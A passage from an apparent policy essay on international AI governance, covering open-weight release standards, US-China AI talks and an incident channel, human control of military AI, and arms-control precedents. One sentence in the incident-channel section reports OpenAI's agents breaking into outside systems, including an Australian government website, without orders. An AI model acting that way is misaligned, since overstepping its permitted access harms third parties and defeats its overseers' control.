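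Both schemes compare a new model partly with those already public. This is reasonable, since withholding a model achieves little if attackers can download a better one. But the standard then loosens whenever a less careful developer publishes a stronger model. Even careful developers could loosen it gradually. If ten developers in turn each publish a model 5% better than the last at some dangerous task, and each considers the increase immaterial, the final model will be 63% better than the one they started from. DeepSeek's policy partly guards against this by requiring staff to record the cumulative risk as well as the amount each model adds.

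Another way to make publication safer would be to remove dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping its general intelligence. Thinking Machines Lab calls this an open research question. The approach looks more promising for specialised knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more harmful, than for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Tencent's reduced version of Hy4 will be a useful test if outsiders try to restore what the company removed.

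### Should American review cover open models?

Hess reported in August 2026 (*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*) that new American guidelines for reviewing advanced models would exempt open-weight models made by American companies. The review is supposed to be voluntary, and the White House had no plans to publish its framework.

One reason against this exemption is that publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. If reviewers miss something in a closed model, its developer can add a safeguard or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June. The developer of an open model can act on a review only before publishing the weights. Supporters of the exemption can answer that American open models have so far been less capable than the best closed ones, and that delays would push users towards Chinese models, which American officials have tested only after their release.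 That is a reason to make the review quick, but a weaker reason to skip it for a future open model as capable as Astra. A rule based on capability, as DeepSeek's levels already are, would treat that model and Astra alike.

A compulsory review would face legal trouble. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing scheme should protect speech regardless. The courts never settled the similar question about encryption code, and the doubt alone made the export rules for encryption harder to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute accepts that people may misuse AI, but warns that extraordinary government interventions have serious downsides and need a correspondingly strong justification. A short test before publication would burden developers less than a ban on open weights or an order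 like the one in June.

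## AI rules among states with different values

The American order of June 2026 cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models, who had no say in the decision. Since 2019, governments have tried to write some AI rules together and have produced many texts. But the two countries that build nearly all the most capable models disagree about what those models may say, who should lead in the technology, and whether any international body should regulate it.

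### What Brussels, Washington and Beijing protect

Under Article 1, the European Union's AI Act (2024) is meant to support innovation and the single market while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law. Lawmakers sorted uses of AI by potential harm. They banned a few, such as reading workers' emotions in most cases, and set stricter requirements for systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. They exempted systems used only for military or national security purposes.

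In January 2025 President Trump made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. In July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, with measures to remove regulations, build data centres and export American technology to allies. In the plan, the White House also told agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and complained that some international bodies had promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values.

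China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that damages national unity. The same article of the Measures requires them to prevent discrimination and respect privacy. That October, China published a *Global AI Governance Initiative* on relations between states. It stresses sovereignty and every country's equal right to develop AI, and opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back.

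These aims overlap more than the slogans do, since no government wants AI to help a terrorist make a biological weapon. Part of the remaining conflict is about interests, such as markets and military advantage. The clearest conflict of values is over political speech. A chatbot that describes how soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 would break Chinese rules, but the US government would hardly consider a chatbot objective if it refused to describe those killings. Companies can sell a different version in each country, though, so governments can cooperate on other issues without settling that conflict first.

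### What other governments ask for

Many other governments worry more about being left without the technology. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) treats AI mainly as a means of development. It calls for investment in computing, data and skills, and for systems that suit African languages and conditions. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, asked for the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance and for fairer access to the technology.

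In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. In July it adopted a Chinese one, with more than 140 co-sponsors, on helping poorer countries build up their AI capacity. The call for such help resembles the non-nuclear states' demand for a right to peaceful reactors. Both resolutions were adopted without a vote, and neither obliges rich countries to provide chips.

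### What governments have signed

| Text | Who supports it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | More than 40 governments, including the United States; the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them | Recommendation |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Signatories include the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan, but not China | Binds states that ratify it, once it is in force |
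| Paris summit statement (2025) | About 60 signatories, including China and India, but not the United States or Britain | None |
| New Delhi summit declaration (2026) | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | None |

In its AI principles, the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, asks governments and developers to respect human rights and democratic values, to make AI transparent and secure, and to hold someone accountable for it. China could endorse the G20's version of the principles because a phrase such as "human-centred" leaves each government to decide what it requires. Despite this loose wording, the principles have had practical effects. European lawmakers based the AI Act's definition of an AI system on the OECD's, so companies face fewer incompatible definitions.

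The Council of Europe's convention is the only binding treaty in the table. It requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Negotiators kept the support of the United States and others by letting each party either apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means. The convention excludes national defence and lets parties exempt national security. The Biden administration signed it in September 2024, but its terms do not bind the United States without ratification.

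The British and American governments refused to sign the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. A year later the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, a set of voluntary commitments, but its chief delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the meeting that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Signing a voluntary declaration is therefore poor evidence that a government would accept binding rules.

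The United Nations is the forum with the widest membership. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who report on the evidence each year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel may not prescribe policy, and the dialogue ends with a summary by its chairs. When the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. In late 2026 the panel was in the first year of a three-year term. The Assembly had scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026, and another was due in New York in 2027. If rival governments came to trust the panel, it could narrow their disputes about facts, but the United States, which has the leading AI companies, opposed its appointment.

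Separate, weaker texts cover military AI. In February 2026, at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a non-binding statement affirming human responsibility for weapons that use AI, but the United States and China declined.

### The incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China reached a narrower agreement on AI. Their trade negotiators met from 20 to 23 September and also discussed AI. According to the Chinese commerce ministry's account, cited in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead the trade talks, set up an AI dialogue within them and held its first session. During Xi Jinping's state visit that week, the two governments also agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

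Both sides published this result in almost the same terms. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports the same two things. But the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while Xinhua continued to use "artificial intelligence".

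The channel between the United States and China can help each government show the other that an AI accident was not an attack. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, including an Australian government website, though no one at the company had ordered it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would convince the other that a similar intrusion into its infrastructure was not deliberate. Neither government wants to start a war over a software accident, and that shared interest is enough for a modus vivendi, a practical arrangement that doesn't require them to agree about values.

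But a telephone call by itself proves little. Suppose that Chinese officials think there is a 20% chance that an intrusion from an American laboratory was deliberate. An American government that had ordered the attack would also call and say it was an accident, so the call should leave their estimate at 20%. If the Americans also send computer logs that an attacker could convincingly fake only one time in four, the estimate falls to about 6%:

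(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8) ≈ 0.06.

Those logs might also reveal how the laboratory works, which is the difficulty that weapons inspectors met.

The two governments left the main terms of the channel open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end. The precedent is also discouraging, since China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

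Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought such working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, even though the summit had produced no major breakthrough. On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be more useful than exchanging general views, although a detailed test for dangerous abilities can itself reveal information that could help someone cause harm.

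### Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xinhua's account, which Global Times (2026) relays, reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The account quotes no agreement on AI and does not mention military AI.

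The next day Bessent went considerably further, telling the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted this among the trip's major achievements. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes such an agreement.

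Trump described his position in different ways. In a speech at the summit, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, although he also called for care with its bad elements. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* contrasted this with Xi's call for cooperation. Afterwards Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*), and at a press conference he spoke of "joint guardrails". These remarks are compatible if "globalist" refers only to international bodies, since two governments can make a deal without one. But before the September summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

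The declaration that Trump and Xi signed with Vladimir Putin on the same day doesn't help. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) lists its main points as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

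### Is it an agreement, and would it bind anyone?

Each government published the terms for the channel and the dialogue, and the terms match. They commit both sides to talk but don't require either to change how it builds or uses AI.

The public evidence on military decisions is one American official's report of a conversation. It may well be accurate, since it is consistent with Xi's remark about human control and with a narrower position the two countries had already taken. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Beijing has not endorsed Bessent's broader version in the same way.

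Bessent's wording also shifted within one interview. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that the technology should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched" without human involvement. These would be very different rules. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can detect and shoot at an incoming missile without waiting for a sailor, so it would break a rule that covered any military decision. Under a rule that covered only the launch of major operations, a general could approve an offensive and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets.

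Neither country would have to give up much under the loosest reading. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but did not require a person to approve each attack. In 2022 China told a UN arms-control meeting that an unacceptable autonomous weapon has five characteristics, among them that nobody can intervene at any stage and that nobody can switch it off. Few armies would want such a weapon. Meanwhile, both countries are automating their militaries. Frudd reports that in September the American Secretary of War announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies.

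"Human control" is thus a broad formula, like those legislators use when they can't settle the details. Xi can use it to mean that the Chinese state stays in charge of AI companies, while an American officer can use it to mean that a person authorises a strike. Agreeing on the phrase settles something only once officials have said which decisions it covers and how much a person must do. An officer who has to approve 120 recommended targets in an eight-hour shift has four minutes for each. He is involved, but he may be doing little more than agreeing with the machine. Liao warns of this under wartime pressure and wants governments to define which decisions humans must make.

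The weakest evidence that the understanding binds would be a Chinese statement repeating Bessent's claim. A joint text with definitions would be stronger, and orders to each country's armed forces forbidding something they now do or plan to do would be stronger still. The strongest evidence would be a case in which one side delays or alters a useful weapon because of the rule. Outsiders would struggle to confirm this, since a drone looks the same whether software or a soldier picked its target. The channel is easier to judge. Its use is more than ceremonial if one government reports an embarrassing accident that the other might never have discovered.

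These tests may come soon. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue, and the presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. But the dialogue is part of the trade talks, and its leaders do not command armed forces. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the United States moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

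### How far do publics differ?

The citizens of different countries may disagree less than the governments that represent them in these talks, or about other things. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries, not including China, with more than 28,000 respondents outside the United States. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

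Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, including China, for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. About 70% thought AI needed regulation. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. The US government's hostility to regulation is therefore not a good guide to what Americans want, and Western wariness of AI is not universal.

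Neither survey measures value disagreement very well. A Korean may be less worried than an Italian because she expects AI to help her at work, which is a belief about facts. And people who all want regulation may want to regulate different things.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) asked visitors to a website whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone, and collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Nearly everywhere, people tended to spare humans over animals and more lives over fewer. They also tended to spare the young over the old, but this preference was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Taiwan. The visitors chose to take part and were disproportionately young men, so the sample does not represent whole populations. The results suggest that people in different cultures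 share some broad priorities but weigh them differently.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and rate the answers. Which models got the highest ratings depended partly on who rated them. A developer who trains a model on average ratings is therefore also choosing whose preferences to average.

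### Principles that everyone could endorse

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the task is to find fair principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to discover the true morality and build it into machines. He considered three ways to find such principles. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, for which human rights are the most promising candidate. The second is to ask what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, a thought experiment that Rawls called the "veil of ignorance". The third is to combine people's actual views by voting or some other method, which requires deciding whose views count.

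*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023), which Gabriel co-wrote, reports five studies that tested the veil with about 2,500 participants. In a typical study, people harvested trees in a group where some had much better plots than others. They chose whether an AI assistant would raise the group's total harvest or help the worst-off player. Those who did not yet know their plot chose to help the worst-off player more often than those who did, and many kept to that choice after learning their position.

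Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed the idea further in *A matter of principle?* (2025). They argue that a developer should not simply make an AI system obey its user, because other people also have claims on how it behaves. In their view, the principles it follows should come from a fair process that takes those claims into account.

The main objection is that states are not behind a veil of ignorance. American officials know that their companies lead, and Chinese officials know that theirs are catching up, so each can see which principle would favour it. Human rights have a related weakness, because nearly every government professes to support them, but China's rules on political content show how little governments agree about what freedom of expression requires. Gabriel can reply that he is asking which principles would be fair, and that a powerful government's refusal does not make a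 principle unfair. That is right, and critics can use such principles to judge a bad deal, but the principles don't give negotiators a way to get a better one.

### Agreement on measures

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a less demanding approach in *Bridging the gap* (2021), which addressed a split among AI policy experts. Some worked on present harms such as biased software, others on the long-term dangers of much more capable systems, and the two groups competed for attention. Stix and Maas urged them to adopt an incompletely theorized agreement in Sunstein's sense and campaign together for policies both could support. One of their examples was protecting public debate and informed decision-making from AI systems that might corrupt them. People can support that because they are worried about the next election or because they fear a misinformed society will mishandle greater dangers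 later.

The proposal applies fairly well to the incident channel, which Washington and Beijing could agree on without agreeing on what to call the technology, let alone on political freedom. It applies less well to military AI, where the governments seem to use the same phrase without yet agreeing on how to measure what it describes.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement can be brittle when circumstances change, which is the main objection to using one between rivals. Experts who fall out over a shared campaign lose some influence, but a government that limits its autonomous weapons for its own reasons may drop the limit when those reasons no longer apply, perhaps in the middle of a war. The method also steers people towards questions they can already agree on, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

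### A patchwork of local rules

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues reject what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that people who reasoned well enough for long enough would end up with the same ethics. They see morality as a set of social conventions that lets people live together despite lasting disagreement. In their view, what counts as appropriate depends on the setting. A joke that suits a comedy club may not suit a funeral, and neither setting's rule is correct for both.

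They draw four recommendations for AI from this. Developers should build systems that take account of context, let communities adapt them to their own norms, and keep adjusting them as those norms change. Authority should be spread over many overlapping bodies at different levels, which they call polycentric governance. The religious and secular schools that each adapt an open model to their own views would fit this approach. It is also rather closer to current practice than Gabriel's proposal, since companies already adjust their chatbots to national law.

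Letting each state set its own AI rules is hardest to defend when the risks cross borders. Suppose that 40 countries each make their own rules for dangerous models, and that each has an independent 2% chance per year of a lapse that lets such a model spread. By the formula for the unilateralist's curse, the chance of at least one lapse in a year is about 55%, and a lapse would affect people in all 40 countries. For example, one country's lax rules could cause a hospital's computers to fail in another country, and respect for local custom would not prevent this.

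Leibo and colleagues can answer that overlapping bodies include international ones, and that parties who don't share a belief can still keep a convention because they would be penalized for breaking it. On this view, countries would let local communities decide a chatbot's manners and opinions, and make common rules only for dangers that spread. But countries would still have to agree on the terms of those rules and the penalties for breaking them, and most penalties have little effect on a large power.

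Local control can also protect whoever holds power locally. A government may present censorship as a community's norm when many of its citizens have never accepted it. Bourke made the same objection to Gray's politics of peace. Countries also disagree about which matters are local. A Chinese official may regard a foreign chatbot's political answers as a cross-border threat, while American officials object that European rules burden American companies.

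## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Britain's limit on embryo research has been in force for 35 years, while the American plan of 1946 for atomic energy never took effect. The table compares these two cases with seven others. "The reluctant" are parties that would have preferred a different rule or none.

| Case | What was disputed | Agreement on the harm | Excludable input | Could anyone check compliance? | Who held the technology | What the reluctant got | How the rule fared |
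|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's fourteen-day limit | Moral status of embryos | Little | Partly: donated embryos | Yes, by counting days | Clinics and laboratories | Licensing, some protection for embryos | In force since 1991, under review |
| UN cloning treaty | Whether to ban research cloning too | On cloned babies only | Partly: human eggs | Doubtful | A few laboratories | Ambiguous wording | No treaty |
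| Atomic energy plan, 1946 | Order of steps, veto, inspection | On atomic war | Uranium, less scarce than hoped | Only with inspections Moscow refused | United States | A promise of later disarmament | Never adopted |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Who may have the bomb | Broad | Enriched uranium, plutonium | Mostly, at declared sites | Five nuclear states, a few suppliers | Reactors, a disarmament pledge, sometimes protection | In force, with nine nuclear-armed countries |
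| Biological Weapons Convention | Inspection, sharing of technology | Broad | None | Hardly | Many states and companies | A promise of peaceful exchange | In force since 1975, with one huge breach |
| Rules for dangerous biology | Whether benefits justify risks | On epidemics, not their likelihood | Public money, made-to-order DNA | In funded laboratories | Universities, companies | Permission to work under conditions | Rewritten repeatedly |
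| American encryption controls | Privacy and trade against surveillance | Little | None | For products, not copied code | Companies and programmers worldwide | Easier exports from 1996 | Mostly abandoned in 2000 |
| Access to frontier AI models | Whom to trust, how open to be | On attacks, not the size of the risk | Unpublished weights, chips | By the developer, on its own service | A few companies | Restricted public versions | New and changing |
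| US-China AI talks, 2026 | Military use, who makes rules | On accidental escalation | Advanced chips | Not for military use | Both parties | Warnings from the other side | A channel but no limits |

Vermeer compared the histories of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that effective controls have mostly focused on physical things. The NPT and the encryption rules fit that pattern, but the Biological Weapons Convention has lasted even though its members have no material they could withhold from one another.

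### Can shared fear replace shared values?

The NPT is the best evidence that shared fear can lead societies with different values to agree on rules, since the superpowers and many smaller states all feared the spread of the bomb. The strongest evidence against this is the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy. Governments proposed it within a year of Hiroshima, when most people already believed atomic war would be a disaster, but they still could not agree.

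In 1946 the superpowers mainly feared each other, and any first step toward controlling the bomb would have left one of them more exposed. By the 1960s they feared third parties getting the bomb, and neither had to give up its own to prevent that. Trager (2022) writes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that arms control generally doesn't happen when it limits the power of the powerful. That goes too far, since New START limited the two largest arsenals for fifteen years, but it limited both equally. Shared fear seems to be enough for an agreement only if the rule doesn't weaken a party against the rival it fears most.

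### Do countable limits last longer?

Britain's fourteen-day limit on embryo research, unchanged since 1991, best supports the claim that precise limits last longer. The Biological Weapons Convention counts most against it, because its test of purpose contains no number and it is sixteen years older than the British limit. Several precise limits also ended much sooner. The 56-bit cap on exported encryption lasted little more than three years, and the United States left the agreement that capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67% after about the same time.

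How long a rule lasts is a poor measure of how well it works. A broad principle may last for decades partly because nobody can prove that a party has broken it. Numerical limits make it clearer who has complied, but they also make it obvious when technology has overtaken the rule, and then people argue about the number and sometimes drop it. These cases show little sign that numerical limits last longer than broad principles.

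### Does it help to pay the reluctant?

The NPT is again the best support. It offered reactors to states without the bomb, some of which also had the protection of a nuclear-armed state. Trager thinks this protection eased their fears about giving up the bomb, and suggests offering protection to states that forgo autonomous weapons.

The encryption controls count most against the claim, because the industry kept lobbying to have the remaining controls lifted after export terms were eased in 1996. The easier terms were worth little compared with the sales companies expected without any controls. A country that wanted reactors but could not make fuel had fewer alternatives, because the main suppliers had agreed on their conditions. Incentives therefore work best when the side offering them controls something the other side can't easily get elsewhere, and can stop supplying it.

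Some rules last even though they give their opponents little. Opponents of all embryo research got little from the British law, but they accepted Parliament's right to make it. The claim that rules last when each side gets enough in return is also hard to disprove, because someone can always say that a country stayed in a treaty because it got enough, or left because it got too little. North Korea, for example, left the NPT despite the aid it had received, but a defender of the claim could say that the aid was too small.

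### Do rules fail when nobody can see a breach?

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest case of a rule failing in this way. Trager argues that such bans matter even when states violate them. When he wrote, only Syria had recently claimed to have biological weapons, and scientists could not admit to working on them. He concedes that nobody can be certain what governments would have built without the Biological Weapons Convention.

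The NPT's history is the strongest evidence against the claim, because the treaty survived Iraq's hidden enrichment programme. In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors uncovered the problem, but other governments still failed to stop it.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, considers such failures typical. It argues that the United States avoids acting on violations to protect negotiations, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The American exit from the Iran agreement in 2018 does not fit this account, since inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. But the institute is right that detecting violations achieves little unless somebody is willing to respond.

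A country can also keep a rule and be unable to prove it, which may be just as dangerous.

### When inspection is itself a threat

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses this case to challenge the usual view that arms control fails because states fear secret cheating. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, but it often refuses because the same visits would show an enemy how to attack it.

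Saddam Hussein had good reason to worry about weapons inspections, because the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. To be sure that Iraq had disarmed, inspectors needed to search the palaces where he lived and question the Special Security Office, which guarded him and had concealed the weapons programmes. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to such places. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

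Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without this problem, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. This is the least certain step in their argument, because a government already supporting coups may want more than disarmament.

In their mathematical model, monitoring has to meet two requirements. It must catch enough cheating to deter it, and it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build more weapons than keep the deal. If no level of monitoring does both, no deal is possible. Leaving out a discount for delay, the first requirement is

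[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period, and τ is the chance that monitors notice an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the two sides' combined savings from the deal, G is what a cheating state gains from having the weapon rather than being caught, and k is the cost of the effort. Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If λ is 10%, monitors must notice at least a third of unfinished efforts. If λ is 20%, they must notice about 88%. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs much closer inspection, which is also more likely to expose other secrets.

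Negotiations between the world wars fit the model well. The great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count in the dockyards. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies, because factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed the "bareness of the cupboard", as the minister in charge of its navy described its shortage of war supplies.

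The Cold War provides similar evidence. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

In the 1980s the two sides found a better solution for medium-range missiles. The United States had proposed inspections anywhere at any time, until its officials realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They then suggested inspecting only one missile factory, using a sensor that would detect banned missiles leaving it without revealing the details of permitted ones. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

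The arms races that Coe and Vaynman discuss account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. These cases were therefore important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending the problem of inspection caused.

### Telling permitted from forbidden uses

Some technologies make this problem worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rate them on two features, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people make and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. An inspector who visits a factory for a widely used technology will see many secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.

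*Dual Use Deception* covers 24 weapons technologies in 29 periods. This table counts the periods in which states made an agreement.

| | Little integrated | Highly integrated |
|---|---|---|
| Uses easy to tell apart | 2 of 2 | 16 of 16, three of them imposed on defeated countries |
| Uses hard to tell apart | 3 of 6 | 1 of 5 |

States reached agreements in all eighteen periods when the uses were easy to tell apart, but in only four of eleven when they were not. Integration made no difference in the first group and may have made some in the second, so the data support the claim about distinguishability better than the claim about integration. The counts also exaggerate the amount of evidence, because a single treaty on conventional forces can cover aircraft, tanks and artillery.

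The history of space technology is more persuasive, because the same technology changed over time. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections, since American intelligence was confident it could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. The Americans insisted it was civilian but struggled to prove it. Three rounds of talks on banning such weapons failed.

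Vaynman and Volpe assigned the ratings themselves and also judged how well each case fitted their theory. Their treatment of chemical and modern biological weapons shows why this is a problem. They rate both as hard to distinguish from civilian technology, of limited military use and common in civilian industry, but only chemical weapons are subject to inspections. Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference by saying that biotechnology companies had more secrets to lose. This is plausible, but it means their theory could have fitted either result.

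They rated only the nuclear and biological technologies among the nine cases. They excluded encryption because it supports weapons but is not itself a weapon. The other ratings below apply their definitions to rules they did not study.

| Case | Uses easy to tell apart? | Highly integrated? | Does the result fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen-day limit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cloning treaty | Not until transfer to a womb | No | Poorly |
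| Atomic energy plan | No | No | Poorly |
| NPT | No | No | Yes, with intrusive inspections |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | In industry | Partly: states signed, but without inspections |
| Rules for dangerous biology | No | In industry | Unclear |
| Encryption controls | No | Yes | Yes, they collapsed |
| Access to AI models | No | Yes | Too early to say |
| US-China AI talks | No | Yes | So far: no limits |

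The two nuclear cases are the most instructive because the technology had the same ratings in 1946 and 1968, but only the second negotiation succeeded. Something else must explain the difference. Vaynman and Volpe discuss nuclear agreements only from 1968 onward, and they don't claim that technology alone decides the outcome.

The test also assumes rivals who fear each other's inspectors, so it is of little use for biological research rules or access to AI models. An American agency can visit a laboratory it funds without either side worrying about war, and an AI company can read requests sent to its own service.

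### How much nine cases can show

The first table compares nine cases on five features: agreement on the harm, an excludable input, checks, few holders, and payment. Even if every answer were yes or no, the features could combine in 32 ways. Nine cases can cover at most nine of those combinations, so nobody can isolate the effect of one feature. The cases also influenced one another. For instance, the people who designed nuclear inspections knew how the 1946 plan had failed.

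Famous cases are over-represented too. Historians write about atomic bombs and germ warfare far more than about disputes that officials settled quietly or technologies that nobody tried to control. Vaynman and Volpe left out computer chips and engines because states had never seriously tried to limit them, and counting them as failures would have made the theory look better than it was. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, looked beyond the familiar American and Russian treaties and found that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones.

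Most outcomes also have several causes. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, but in 1972 they signed a treaty limiting missiles. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the change. In another study, Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the move of military missiles into underground silos while space rockets still used open launch pads. Other scholars point to the Cuban missile crisis and the growing equality of the two arsenals.

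Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* says that verification matters only once both sides are open to a deal. Domestic politics may affect whether they are. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

The verdicts also depend on what counts as success. The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted, which counts against the second claim, but it also failed in that one of its main sponsors ignored it, which supports the fourth. Judging the convention as only a success or only a failure would mean giving up one of those results.

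## Whether the nuclear and biological models suit AI

By June 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had both called for an international AI agency resembling the IAEA. Wired-Gov's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) objected that comparing AI with nuclear weapons was distorting the debate about regulation. Proposals have since become more detailed, and most now rest on a narrower comparison between enriched uranium and compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Their supporters think governments could control compute much as they control uranium.

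### Chips in the place of uranium

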